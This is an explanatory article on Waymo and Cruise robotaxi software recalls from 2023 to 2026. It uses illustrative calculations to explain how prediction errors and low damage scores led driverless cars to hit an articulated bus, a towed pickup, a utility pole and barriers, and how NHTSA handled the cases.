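# Waymo and Cruise robotaxi recalls: why driverless cars repeatedly misjudged towed vehicles, buses, poles and school buses

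## How driverless taxis perceive, predict and plan, and what a recall means for them

A robotaxi is a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Passengers hail it through an app, and an automated driving system (ADS), meaning the car's sensors, computers and software, does all the driving. Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, both put robotaxis on American streets. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Between 2023 and 2026, both companies recalled their software because the cars had misjudged things that most drivers eventually encounter: a bus that bends in the middle, a pickup truck being towed, a utility pole, a chain across the road, a school bus with its red lights flashing, and a coned-off freeway lane. Each time, the company filed a report with the National Highway Traffic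 Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety.

Cruise's robotaxi service has ended. The company reported in NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) that it had resumed driving in May 2024, with human supervision, after a suspension. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Waymo, which still runs its service, recalled 444 cars in early 2024. In November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put its whole fleet at 4,488.

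### From sensors to steering

Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a city street at 10 metres per second, about 22 miles per hour, and a delivery van is stopped at the kerb ahead.

Before Waymo starts service in an area, it maps the lane markers, stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks there. The car's software matches this map against live sensor data to work out the car's position. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map a "prior", meaning a starting assumption that the software weighs along with the sensor data. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the three-dimensional shape of the street. Cameras pick up colour and lettering, such as a red light or a street sign. Radar measures distance and speed, and keeps working in rain and fog.

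Perception software turns all this into objects. For our street, its output includes the size and position of a stationary van. Prediction software then forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The van might stay put, pull out and drive away, or pull out and stop, and the software has to allow for all three at once. The planner uses the map, objects and forecasts to choose the car's path and speed. The brakes, motor and steering carry out that choice, and the cycle repeats with new sensor data.

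A car can perceive the van correctly and still hit it if the software mispredicts how the van will move. Suppose the van pulls out and stops across the lane, 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. The distance the car needs to stop is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration, so a firm stop at 4 metres per second squared takes 12.5 metres. But suppose the software keeps predicting that the van will drive away, so the planner holds the car's speed. After one second 15 metres remain, which is still enough for the same firm stop. After two seconds 5 metres remain, and stopping in time would require a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, which is about the limit of good tyres on dry asphalt and leaves no margin for brake lag.

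The software can also misjudge how much an object matters. Suppose the van drives off and leaves something in the lane. If it is a plastic bag, an emergency stop would be more dangerous than driving on, but that isn't true of a steel loading ramp. The software therefore has to grade objects by how harmful it would be to hit them, and Waymo's perception system does this with what the company calls a damage score. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed a low damage score among the conditions under which its cars could hit a pole. If the system gives a steel ramp the same score as a plastic bag, the planner may not steer around it, even if the lidar has outlined it sharply.

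Today's software is not divided so neatly into stages. Waymo (2021) named perception, behaviour prediction and planning as major parts of its fifth-generation system, which it later recalled. Since its early days, the company has moved from many specialised models towards fewer, larger ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, another interprets rare and complicated scenes, and a shared decoder both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory. The models still produce explicit objects along the way, which other software can check. Waymo and Cruise wrote most of their recall reports in the older terms of perception and prediction, so dividing the software into stages is still the best way to understand them.

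According to Waymo, a separate layer of software checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and the cars carry independent collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop them if the main system fails to respond. These safeguards help less when the forecast is wrong, because a path through the van's present position breaks no rule if the van is forecast to have left by the time the car arrives. A checker needs a better forecast than the one used for the plan to catch the error.

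### Triggering conditions, latent weaknesses and regressions

Every part works in the van example, including the sensors, computer and brakes. Engineers treat this kind of danger separately from the failure of a part, and it has its own standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022).

The standard defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a driving scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. (The full definition also covers failures to prevent or detect foreseeable misuse, which matters little for a car without a driver.) In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake. It activates a weakness that ISO calls a functional insufficiency, in this case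 low accuracy in perception. A functional insufficiency may be a limit of the technology or a gap in the specification, for instance if nobody thought to include an uncommon road sign in the requirements. The manufacturer may not know about it.

In the van example, harm requires both the triggering condition, which is the van stopping halfway out, and a weakness in prediction. The standard also covers weaknesses that lead to hazardous behaviour only in combination. Waymo's pole recall looks like such a case, because the company listed four conditions, including a missing road edge on the map, that all had to hold before a collision could occur.

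A latent flaw is in the software from the start of the recalled period but shows only when the car meets the condition that triggers it, which can take years if the condition is rare. In Waymo's recall over the towed truck, the recalled period began in March 2022, but the collisions did not happen until December 2023 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, 2024).

A regression is a fault that an update introduces into previously acceptable behaviour. The school bus recall is a clear example. The cars already had long-standing features to keep them from holding up buses, but Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the unsafe behaviour "only manifested" with a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.

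Cruise's recall over the articulated bus is harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company traced the fault to software released on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. That suggests a regression, but Cruise did not say how its earlier software had handled articulated buses.

### A recall when the manufacturer owns every car

For the owner of a private car, a recall usually means a letter from the manufacturer and a trip to a dealer. Waymo and Cruise had never sold their cars, so they had no owners to notify. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo explained that its filing over the towed truck served to inform the public of a software update. By the time it filed, every affected car had been running the new software for about a month.

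Customers did not have to take a car to a garage, though the cars may have needed a shop visit for the pole recall. *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Recalled After Driving Into Pole* (Hope, 2024) described an over-the-air update, while The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score* said Waymo's engineers reportedly installed it in person at the company's shop.

Companies often file a recall after fixing the cars, but not always. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the first freeway recall on 8 June 2026, and the company began updating cars eight days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In a weather-related recall the same year, the remedy was still under development, and NHTSA told Waymo to send an amended report describing it. In the meantime, a company can impose an operational restriction, a limit on where or when the cars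 may drive. Waymo's remedy for closed freeway lanes in November 2026 was to take the cars off freeways.

Both companies have called their filings voluntary, which is true only in that they determined themselves, without an order from the regulator, NHTSA, that the defects were related to safety. Once a manufacturer or NHTSA has made that determination, federal regulations (*49 C.F.R. Part 573*) require the manufacturer to report the defect within five working days. Waymo wrote in the towed-truck report that it was filing to meet its notification obligations.

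The recall report is a form of three or four pages. The manufacturer enters the number of systems involved, the share of them with the defect, the software dates, the defect and its risk, a chronology and the remedy. The share was 100 per cent in each of these cases, because the recall covers a software version and every car with that version has the weakness. NHTSA's form also has a space for the cause. Waymo gave no cause in its reports on the towed truck, the utility pole, the chains and gates, the school buses or the freeway construction zones, so the public account of what went wrong inside the software in those cases consists of a few sentences in which the company describes the defect. Only some of these descriptions are precise. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for example, Waymo attributed its collisions with chains and gates to how the software detected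 the objects or how it responded to them, which rules out few possible faults.

### NHTSA and the NTSB

NHTSA learns of problems from crash reports as well as recall reports. Its Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, under the agency's legal authority to gather information on crashes and potential defects (NHTSA, 2021). Cruise reported its collision with the bus the next day. NHTSA has since relaxed the order. Companies must now report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly, with a property damage threshold for the latter, according to the Federal Register.

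The order covers only crashes, so NHTSA has to learn in other ways about a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything. When the agency opened an investigation of Waymo in May 2024, its *ODI Resume* (2024) listed 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. NHTSA learned of the collisions from Waymo's own reports and of other incidents, such as cars driving in the opposing lane or entering construction zones, from public sources. The recall over chains and gates followed a year later.

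The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it does not regulate and cannot order a recall. NHTSA opened a defect investigation into the school bus incidents in October 2025. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gave preliminary findings on a Waymo car that passed a bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

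### The recalls and the three kinds of repetition

| What the cars misjudged | Company and year | Systems recalled | Collisions reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus | Cruise, 2023 | 300 | 1 | NHTSA, Cruise no. 23-01 |
| Towed pickup truck | Waymo, 2024 | 444 | 2, with the same truck | NHTSA, 24E-013 |
| Utility pole | Waymo, 2024 | 672 | 1 | NHTSA, 24E-049 |
| Chains and gates | Waymo, 2025 | 1,212 | 16 | NHTSA, 25E-034 |
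| Stopped school buses | Waymo, 2025 | 3,067 | None; 12 traffic citations | NHTSA, 25E084 |
| Freeway construction zones | Waymo, 2026 | 3,871 | None listed; 13 entries | NHTSA, 26E035 |
| Closed freeway lanes | Waymo, 2026 | 4,488 | None; 11 incidents | Rivers, on 26E086 |

Some recalls in the table are based on less evidence than the number of recalled cars suggests. The bus and pole recalls are each based on a single collision, and the school bus recall is based on none. Waymo filed the last recall in the table together with another, over cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) dates both to just after the state's ban.

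The rows show different kinds of repetition. In Phoenix in December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck several minutes apart, because the tow truck pulling it had driven on after the first contact. That was too little time to write, test and install new software, so only a warning to the other cars, or an order to stop them, could have prevented the second collision.

Waymo's cars hit many different chains and gates, all the same kind of obstacle, from December 2022 to December 2024. Two years is long enough to learn from one collision before the next, so these collisions help show how quickly Waymo fixed a known weakness.

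In both the school bus and freeway cases, the behaviour came back after a fix. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but the Austin car passed a school bus eight weeks later. For the freeway problem, new software reached the whole driverless fleet in June 2026, but cars were entering closed lanes again by October. This does not prove that the original faults remained. The Austin car had stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance, about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB found that the agent answered no.

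## Misjudged motion: the articulated bus and the towed pickup truck

Cruise's 2023 recall and Waymo's February 2024 recall both came from errors in predicting how large vehicles in plain view would move. The vehicle was an articulated bus in Cruise's case and a pickup truck attached to the back of a tow truck in Waymo's. Both obstacles had two connected parts that could not move independently, and the software misjudged that connection.

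### The bus on Haight Street

On 23 March 2023, a city bus on Haight Street in San Francisco pulled out from a stop into the lane ahead of a driverless Cruise car, then halted. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote in the company's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* that the car braked too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt, and The Robot Report quoted a Cruise statement that the car had no passengers. Vogt described the damage to the car as minor, but Claims Journal, which took the street name from Cruise's report to California, called it moderate.

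The articulated bus, which had a front and a rear section, belonged to Muni, San Francisco's public transit operator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise said the error required three conditions, in order. The car first had to perceive both sections of the bus. The bus then had to move so that its rear section completely hid the front. Finally, the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds of the front disappearing. On Haight Street, the car perceived both sections while the bus was leaving its stop, then lost sight of the front as the bus moved into the lane.

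According to Vogt's post, the software had registered the front section and identified the bus as one that could bend, so it treated the sections as connected, predicted a path for the front and had the rear take the same path. This normally works well, because the front turns first and the rear follows. Once the front was out of sight, though, the software had no new measurements of it. It kept predicting that the front, and therefore the rear, was moving forward in traffic, but the rear, which was right in front of the car, was slowing down.

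Driving software needs to remember hidden objects, because forgetting a cyclist every time a van passed in between would be dangerous. But on Haight Street, the software relied on its guess about the hidden front section of the bus over its measurement of the visible rear. The joint lets the two sections swing but not separate, so on a straight road they must travel at the same speed. If the rear is slowing, so is the front, even when it's hidden. The software could have used the measurement to correct its guess.

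Cruise's conditions also imply that the car would have done better with less information. If it had come up directly behind the bus and never perceived the front section, the software would have had no front section to remember, and would presumably have treated the rear section as a separate vehicle and braked for it. The limit of a few seconds suggests that the remembered front section affected the software only briefly, though Cruise did not explain why.

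Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, gave a different account in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that Cruise had blamed a model that estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus, and that the model had rejected lidar data that correctly detected it. In its published explanation, Cruise said nearly the opposite on the first point, that the software had recognised the bus as articulated. Cruise did not mention rejected lidar data in its post or recall report. In both accounts, the sensors had detected the back of the bus, but the software relied instead on a model of how buses behave.

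Cummings offered the crash as an example of "model drift", in which a model goes out of date because the world has changed, for instance when a fleet moves to a city with different buses. That explanation doesn't fit very well, because Cruise's cars were already encountering articulated buses every day and the company traced the fault to its own January 2023 software release.

Cruise had recalled software over a prediction error once before. In June 2022 one of its cars stopped halfway through a left turn and an oncoming Prius hit it. The crash injured two people, and Cruise later recalled the software in 80 vehicles, Claims Journal reported. Cummings, drawing on an analysis by the car safety expert Michael Woon, wrote that the software had predicted the Prius would make a turn that no car could have made at that speed. The bus crash was the second time in a year that a Cruise car had acted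 on a physically impossible prediction.

### How late is too late

Cruise has not published the car's speed before it braked, its distance from the bus or the length of the delay, so the following numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose the bus and the car are both travelling at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph), with 8 metres between them. The bus brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and the car can brake at 5. Using the stopping distance v²/2a, the bus needs 8²/(2 × 2.5) = 12.8 metres to stop and the car needs 8²/(2 × 5) = 6.4 metres. The car has the original gap plus the distance the bus covers while stopping, 20.8 metres in all. Take away the 6.4 metres it needs for braking, and 14.4 metres remain that it can afford to cover at full speed:

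t = (8 + 12.8 − 6.4) / 8 = 1.8 seconds

If the car starts to brake more than 1.8 seconds after the bus does, it hits the bus. If it starts one second late, it stops with 6.4 metres to spare and the passengers may notice nothing unusual. If it starts 2.0 seconds late, it is travelling at 4.3 metres per second (just under 10 mph) when it hits the bus, which is moving at about 1.2 metres per second. The car's speed is then close to the one Cruise reported, but many other combinations of speed, gap and delay would give the same result.

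The example also shows why this kind of error is hard to catch early. A forecast that the bus will hold its speed is wrong by only 0.3 metres half a second after the bus starts braking, 1.25 metres after one second, and about 4 metres after 1.8 seconds. The error grows with the square of the time, so it is small while braking would still be easy. Software that waits for a large discrepancy before abandoning its forecast has used up most of its margin by the time it reacts.

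The recall covered 300 units of Cruise's automated driving system, the number running the affected software when the crash happened. Cruise wrote that the fault had caused no other collisions and that the scenario would not recur after an update two days after the crash.

### The pickup truck in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix, Arizona, driving straight ahead in the shared middle lane for left turns. The pickup sat at an angle, partly sticking out into the traffic lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car then touched the same pickup.

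Waymo's crash reports give more exact times for the two contacts than its recall report did. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-7013*, the first car was heading south at 10:25 a.m. Pacific time, with a listed speed of 35 mph. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-6878*, the second car was heading east at 23 mph at 10:27, which left very little time for anyone to warn it. The tow truck had evidently turned onto another street with the pickup still askew. This fits The Drive's *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes* (2024), which places the two contacts in different locations.

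Neither car had riders, according to Waymo, and nobody was injured. The collisions did little damage despite the vehicles' speeds because the cars were moving in the same direction as the pickup and closed on it slowly. Waymo's recall covered 444 vehicles.

In describing the defect, Waymo repeatedly noted that the pickup's rearmost axle had "a significant steer angle applied". The pickup was facing backwards, so its rearmost wheels were its front wheels, the ones that steer, and somebody had left them turned. This kept the pickup at a persistent angle to the tow truck, so it did not track behind it.

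### Why the pickup stayed crooked

A rolling wheel moves easily in the direction it points and strongly resists sliding sideways. When a tow truck drives straight at a steady speed and the pickup behind it has stopped swinging, the whole pickup moves straight along the road, so its grounded wheels must point along the road too. If those wheels are turned 20 degrees relative to the pickup's body, the body must be angled 20 degrees from the road in the opposite direction.

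In symbols, let δ be the steer angle of the wheels, θ the angle of the body to the road, L the distance from the hitch back to the grounded axle, and x the distance the truck has driven. If the wheels don't slip sideways, the body's angle changes according to

dθ/dx = −sin(θ + δ) / (L cos δ)

The angle stops changing when it is equal and opposite to the steer angle (θ = −δ). The tow truck holds the hitch end behind itself, so the axle at the other end is off to one side by L sin δ. With L = 3.5 metres and δ = 20 degrees, the offset is 3.5 × 0.342, or about 1.2 metres, a third of the width of a typical traffic lane. These figures are again illustrative, because Waymo has not published the pickup's dimensions or the angle of its wheels.

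The same equation describes an ordinary trailer, whose wheels are fixed straight ahead (δ = 0). If such a trailer is slightly out of line, each L metres of straight driving reduces its angle to about 37 per cent of what it was. With L at 3.5 metres, 95 per cent of the angle is gone after 10.5 metres, roughly two car lengths. A trailer that is out of line is therefore nearly always in a turn or just coming out of one, and a driver who sees one sticking out into the next lane can reasonably expect it to swing back in.

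The pickup in Phoenix was not going to swing back into line behind the tow truck. Waymo said its software had predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly, but did not say what the prediction was. The software may have expected the pickup to fall into line, as a trailer would, or to travel in the direction its body pointed, as a car does under its own power. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle angled at 20 degrees to the lane and moving in the direction it points would shift sideways by 3.4 metres in one second, nearly the width of a lane.

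Either error would have shifted the pickup's predicted path to the left, out of the Waymo car's lane. The planner would then have treated the lane as about to clear, with little reason to slow down much or move over. Contact at the front left of the car is what one would expect if it carried on.

### What the two errors have in common

The failures differed. Cruise's software represented the connection between the two halves of the bus but relied on the half it could not observe. In Phoenix, the tow truck and the angle of the wheels determined all of the pickup's motion. Any forecast that it would return to line or head off along its own axis was wrong, because the pickup could not move independently.

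A much simpler method would have done better both times. If the Cruise software had measured the speed of the bus's rear section, noticed it falling and extended that trend, the car would have braked sooner. If the Waymo software had assumed that the pickup would keep moving as it had been, crooked and half in the lane, it would have been right. Robotaxis shouldn't necessarily use this method everywhere, because it would do badly with a bus that is starting to turn, but it might be useful as a check on the more sophisticated forecast. If the simple method predicts that the lane will be blocked and the sophisticated one predicts that it will be clear, slowing down for a second would do little harm.

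Research from 2025 and 2026 on linked vehicles deals mainly with how a towing truck can track its own trailer. This is easier than the problem in Phoenix because the truck can measure its own speed and steering, but it is still unsolved. According to *Hybrid Machine Learning for Articulation Angle Estimation of Truck-Semitrailer Combinations* (2026), the angle between truck and trailer matters for tracking the trailer and predicting its motion, but commercial trucks rarely have hardware that measures it directly. Many methods that work from the geometry of motion need a starting value for the angle, and may get it by assuming that the angle is zero while the truck drives straight. That assumption is sound for an ordinary trailer but was wrong for the pickup in Phoenix.

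*Model-Based Trailer-Sway Suppression for Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes a controller, tested in simulation, that counters a trailer's side-to-side swaying. The trailer carries no sensors, so the controller uses the towing vehicle's existing sensors to work out how fast the trailer is rotating and its angle to the towing vehicle. Cruise's software also needed to infer the state of one body from measurements of another connected to it, but it got that reasoning backwards.

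Other groups have been building the data that such software would learn from. *TruckV2X* (2025) is a simulated dataset made partly because little data existed on how trailers block a truck's view. *Mind the Hitch* (2026) also uses a simulator, to study cameras mounted on a trailer, whose position relative to the truck changes as the hitch rotates. In both, the trailer is part of the automated vehicle. *TruckDrive* (2026), a highway driving dataset, is closer to a robotaxi's problem because its human annotators labelled other vehicles on the road, including both the cabins and the trailers of semi-trucks. Such labels can teach software that a truck has two parts, but not, by themselves, what one part must do when the other brakes. A semi-truck also moves much more predictably than a pickup being towed backwards with its wheels turned.

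### How rare were these situations?

Both companies emphasized how rare the circumstances were. Cruise told NHTSA that the fault arose in "certain rare circumstances" and called the crash anomalous and singular. Waymo's report described such a combination of vehicles as "exceptionally" rare and the likelihood of meeting one as "exceptionally" low. The two companies were describing different kinds of rarity, and the claim is better supported for Waymo than for Cruise.

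Articulated buses are common in San Francisco. SFMTA's *35 Years of Muni Artics* (2019) marked 35 years of their service on some of the city's busiest lines. METRO Magazine reported a Muni purchase of 200 standard buses and up to 163 articulated ones, which would make articulated buses as much as 45 per cent of the order. SamTrans, the operator in the neighbouring county, lists 315 vehicles for its fixed routes, of which 55 are articulated. Cruise's filing, as quoted by Claims Journal, described the defect as also covering tractor trailers.

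Vogt conceded that the bus's behaviour was "reasonable and predictable" and that Cruise's cars met buses like it every day. But he argued that the combination of the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and when the bus slowed down was rare. Cruise ran extensive simulations and found that similar incidents were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions.

The simulations are the best evidence for Cruise's position, but the company published no figures from them. The three conditions in the recall report don't look especially unusual on their own. Any articulated bus that pulls out in front of a car is likely to show both its sections, then hide the front one behind the rear as it straightens up. The bus then only has to slow down within a few seconds, as city buses often do for lights, traffic and pedestrians. There must have been many times when all three conditions held and the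 car still had enough room to stop, as it does in the illustration above when the delay is one second. The fault could therefore have been active often, even if it rarely caused a collision.

Vogt's other evidence was that Cruise's cars had driven over a million miles without a driver and had no other collision related to the issue. However, the faulty release was only ten weeks old, and he did not say how many of those miles the cars had driven with it. Even if they had driven all of them with it, one collision is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If such collisions happen at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for one collision in a million miles runs from one in 40 million miles to one in 180,000.

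Vehicles with something in tow are common, so robotaxis meet them in ordinary traffic. About 361,000 vehicles towing trailers were involved in crashes in the United States in 2024, according to *Model-Based Trailer-Sway Suppression for Autonomous Passenger Vehicles*. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a collision in Atlanta in October 2026. A pickup with a trailer, driving the wrong way along a one-way street, turned right beside a Waymo car that had stopped for it, and the side of the trailer struck the car. The car's passenger went to hospital with what Waymo described as alleged minor injuries. Nothing in the report points to a fault in Waymo's software, but the collision illustrates how a trailer takes a different path through a turn from the vehicle towing it.

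Shabani Kwizera, a truck driver in Phoenix who used a loading dock next to a Waymo depot, thought Waymo's cars made too little allowance for this. In *What happens when a Waymo gets confused?*, from the local television station ABC15, he described a 2024 collision between a Waymo car and a semi-truck in the depot's driveway as the truck turned right. The car had come up on the truck's right, in the driver's blind spot. Kwizera said a human driver would have left the truck room to turn. This is one witness's opinion, and it doesn't establish what the car's software had predicted.

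Waymo claimed only that it is rare for a towed vehicle to stay at an angle because its wheels are turned, and there is no obvious reason to doubt this. By February 2024 Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver, and the company reported collisions with only one such vehicle, a pickup truck. But both Waymo cars known to have come up behind the pickup in the next lane hit it, on different streets and at different speeds. Other Waymo cars may have passed it safely without anyone reporting it.

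Cruise's cars, by contrast, met a common situation and rarely failed in it. The number of collisions depends on how often cars meet a situation and how often they then fail, and a company can only do something about the second. A larger fleet also meets rare situations more often. Late in 2024 Waymo told ABC15 that its paid trips covered a million miles a week. If its cars met a pickup like this one once in every 10 million miles, which is only a guess from a single case, they would meet one about every ten weeks. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told the station that rare events were going to "matter more".

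NHTSA evidently did not consider the collisions' rarity reason enough to drop the matter. Waymo discussed the Phoenix collisions with the agency five times between 15 December 2023 and 7 February 2024. In its recall report, the company wrote that its analysis had confirmed their low severity and exceptionally low likelihood, and that it had carefully considered the points NHTSA raised. Its Safety Board then decided that Waymo should file a recall, citing the collisions' "unique characteristics".

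### The tree on the truck

Three months after that recall, a video posted to Instagram on 13 May 2024 showed another Waymo car in Phoenix swerving repeatedly as it followed a landscaping truck with a tree in the back. The person who posted it wrote that the car had headed towards the kerb several times during a short drive down 15th Avenue, but was "not sure" whether the tree was the problem. *Viral Waymo Swerving Vehicle Video Demonstrates Potential Dangers of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a page on the website of the injury law firm Phillips Law, quotes the caption.

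Ten days later NHTSA put the video on the list of incidents in its new investigation of Waymo. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists it as "repeated lane departures while following towed tree". For each incident, the agency asked Waymo to briefly explain the software's decisions and to provide the car's video next to a rendering of its planned path and the paths it had predicted for other road users. That evidence would show whether the car had perceived the tree correctly and then predicted that the tree would do something impossible.

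Without that evidence, one can only guess. Software that recognises a tree has good reason to predict that it will stay still, but a tree on a truck moves at the speed of traffic. If the software kept switching between treating the object as a tree to steer around and as a truck to follow, the car might well weave from side to side. A more mundane possibility is that branches hung over the sides of the truck and swayed, and the car kept moving over to give them room. Koopman told ABC15, speaking about self-driving cars in general, that a system faced with something unlike its training examples "often has false confidence".

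NHTSA seems to have had a similar suspicion. On 11 June, in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), the agency asked how Waymo's system accounts for "objects that are normally stationary, but are detected as moving", and gave objects towed in a trailer as an example. It did not mention the tree, but the question fits the video closely. The question also goes further than the February recall, which dealt with a vehicle that moved differently than the software expected, because it covers objects that the software might not expect to move at all.

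The agency closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing its own data analysis and two recalls Waymo had filed while the investigation was open (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). One recall concerned a utility pole and the other chains and gates, and neither addressed towed objects.

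## Fixed objects scored as harmless: the utility pole, chains and gates

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove into a utility pole. Unlike the bus in San Francisco and the pickup in Phoenix, the pole was not moving, so the software did not have to forecast where it would go. Waymo linked the crash to a low damage score, its perception system's rating of how harmful hitting an object would be. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars also had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. The company did not say whether damage scores played any part in those collisions.

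### The pole in the alley

The car was empty and on its way to pick up a passenger. Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, described its route through an alley with wooden poles on both sides. The poles stood at road level rather than on a kerb, and yellow stripes along each side of the alley marked the path for vehicles. As the car pulled over, it hit a pole at 8 mph. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody. Koopman wrote in *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) that the pole had a minor dent and was still in service.

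Late detection does not seem to have been the problem, because the perception system had to detect the pole to score it. Even if it had detected the pole very late, the car could have avoided it. The car was travelling at 8 miles per hour, or about 3.6 metres per second, and firm braking at 4 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 1.6 metres.

### Four conditions at once

Waymo's 10 June recall report to NHTSA lists the four conditions for a collision with a pole or similar permanent object.

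The pole had to stand within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge on Waymo's map between it and the surface the car could drive on. A kerb is a familiar hard edge, and a car that stays on its side of the kerb doesn't hit the poles behind it. The Phoenix alley had no kerb, and Koopman pointed out that its whole surface was drivable except where there was a pole, since garages opened onto it.

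For the crash to happen, the perception system also had to give the pole a low damage score, and the pole had to be in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over. Koopman suspected that the car could have driven down the centre of the alley without trouble.

Finally, there had to be nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid. This suggests that Waymo's cars may sometimes have missed a pole only because they were avoiding something next to it, such as a parked car or a rubbish bin. The recalled software dates from 17 March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for 26 months before a car met all four conditions and crashed.

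### How a wrong score can stay hidden

Waymo has not published how its planner uses damage scores, so this example is invented. Suppose the planner multiplies the probability of contact by the damage score to get an expected harm, and goes ahead with a manoeuvre if that is smaller than the benefit. Pulling over has a benefit of 2, and the probability of hitting the pole on the way is 0.9. If the pole has a damage score of 1, the expected harm is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is less than 2, so the car drives on into the pole. If the score is 100, the expected harm is 90 and the car stops.

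Better sensors would not help the car with the low score, because even if it were certain to hit the pole, the expected harm would be only 1, which is less than the benefit. With a score of 100, the car would stop whenever the probability of contact was above 0.02.

The same arithmetic shows how such an error could go unnoticed for years. Suppose that driving down the middle of the alley also has a benefit of 2, with a 0.01 probability of hitting the pole. Suppose too that a bin beside the pole would have a score of 20 and a 0.5 probability of contact, adding 10 to the expected harm. Finally, assume that the planner never crosses a hard road edge.

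| Situation | Pole scored 1 (wrong) | Pole scored 100 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard road edge on the map in front of the pole | Path ruled out | Path ruled out |
| Driving down the middle of the alley | Harm 0.01: drives on | Harm 1: drives on |
| Pulling over, with a bin beside the pole | Harm 10.9: stops | Harm 100: stops |
| Pulling over, with nothing beside the pole | Harm 0.9: hits the pole | Harm 90: stops |

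The score affects the car's behavior only in the last row, where all of Waymo's conditions hold. In every other row, an outside observer could not tell whether the score was right.

A real planner compares many possible paths, which makes the crash harder to explain. If a clear spot a few metres further on had a benefit of 1.5, even the planner with the wrong score would have chosen it, because pulling over at the pole is worth only 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. Perhaps there was no such spot. Otherwise, the pole's score must have been much lower than 1 on this scale, or the software ignored objects with low scores.

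Waymo holds a patent on software that ignores some objects in roughly this way. *Determining drivability of objects for autonomous vehicles* (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that first sets aside vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, then classifies another object in the car's path as drivable or not drivable. The car keeps to its path if the object is classified as drivable, meaning that the car can drive over it without being damaged. Under this method, a pole would go through the same test as a cardboard box, and wrongly classifying it as drivable once would be enough for the car to keep driving towards it. Waymo applied for the patent in 2016, and the patent does not establish what the recalled software did.

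### Why Waymo changed both the software and the map

Waymo wrote that it had updated the software to respond better to poles and had added hard road edges around them on its map. Either change would have prevented the Phoenix crash, because the crash required all four conditions and each change removes one.

Koopman regarded the map change as only a workaround. He thought that the map was correct, because the alley was drivable, and that the software had correctly identified the utility pole. He speculated that Waymo had given each type of object a setting for whether it was acceptable to hit, and that the setting for utility poles was wrong. If so, the mistake would have applied to every utility pole. Koopman called this the simplest of several possibilities.

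Waymo's wording slightly suggests that the system may instead have estimated a score for each object separately and got most poles right. The company listed the low score as a condition that might or might not hold, which would be odd if every pole had one. This affects how much one can expect of the software fix. One correction can fix a wrong setting for a whole type of object, but if the software estimates each score from sensor data, an update can make bad estimates rarer without ruling them out.

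Waymo also disagreed with Koopman about the map. A spokesperson told Wessling that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue", and the recall report described the new edges as a way to make the map meet Waymo's specifications near poles. Both accounts could be right, since the map could have shown the alley's surface accurately but lacked an edge that the specifications required.

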